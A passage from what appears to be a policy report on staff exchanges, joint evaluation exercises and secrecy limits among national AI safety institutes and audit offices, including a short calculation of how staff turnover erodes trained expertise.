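| Joint investigation | Collects evidence and tests explanations | Work on a case whose answer nobody knows | Let her lead a small case under supervision |

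Visits are the cheapest of these options and are easy to arrange. Like UNESCO's roundtable for AI supervisors, they mainly show how others divide the work. Joint investigations teach the most difficult skill, but they can't be scheduled in advance because they depend on an accident happening, and the lead investigator may not have much time for a beginner.

Joint exercises are the most practical way for auditors and evaluators to learn from each other. The network could invite two auditors from each national audit office to its next exercise. While the evaluators repaired the tests, the auditors would trace the claims in the draft report back to the run logs. They could also check whether the teams had agreed on rules for "NA" before seeing the results.

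### Where exchanges go wrong

A visitor should bring a real problem, such as a test report that her own office couldn't assess, and work through it with her hosts. A visit filled with presentations can be wasted, because she may spend three days hearing about the other office's strategy and never open a file. Once home, she should use the method she learned on another report within a month, before she forgets the details.

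Secrecy limits what visitors can see and repeat. Even in aviation, accredited representatives may not disclose an investigation's progress or findings without the consent of the country running it. AI institutes have similar worries about hacking data and ways around a model's safeguards. UK AISI reports that network members discussed how much to share when they met the AI industry. Canada's institute has since argued for being as open as possible about methods while keeping dangerous data and attack details private.

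The joint exercises largely avoided the problem by using public benchmarks. The pilot and the second exercise's language tests also used models whose weights anyone can download. That made cooperation easier, but participants didn't practise testing an unreleased model under a developer's confidentiality rules. If two institutes both have access to such a model, their staff could work on it together, provided the developer agrees before the visit.

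Offices may also keep sending the same few people. Their knowledge of the other institutes and of what went wrong last time is useful, but the office loses it when they leave. If each trained person has a 20% chance of quitting in any year, independently of the others, the chance that a given person leaves within three years is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The chance that all of them will have left by then is about 24% with two trained people and under 3% with five.

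An office could send one experienced person and one newcomer each time, and have the newcomer run the next practice test at home.
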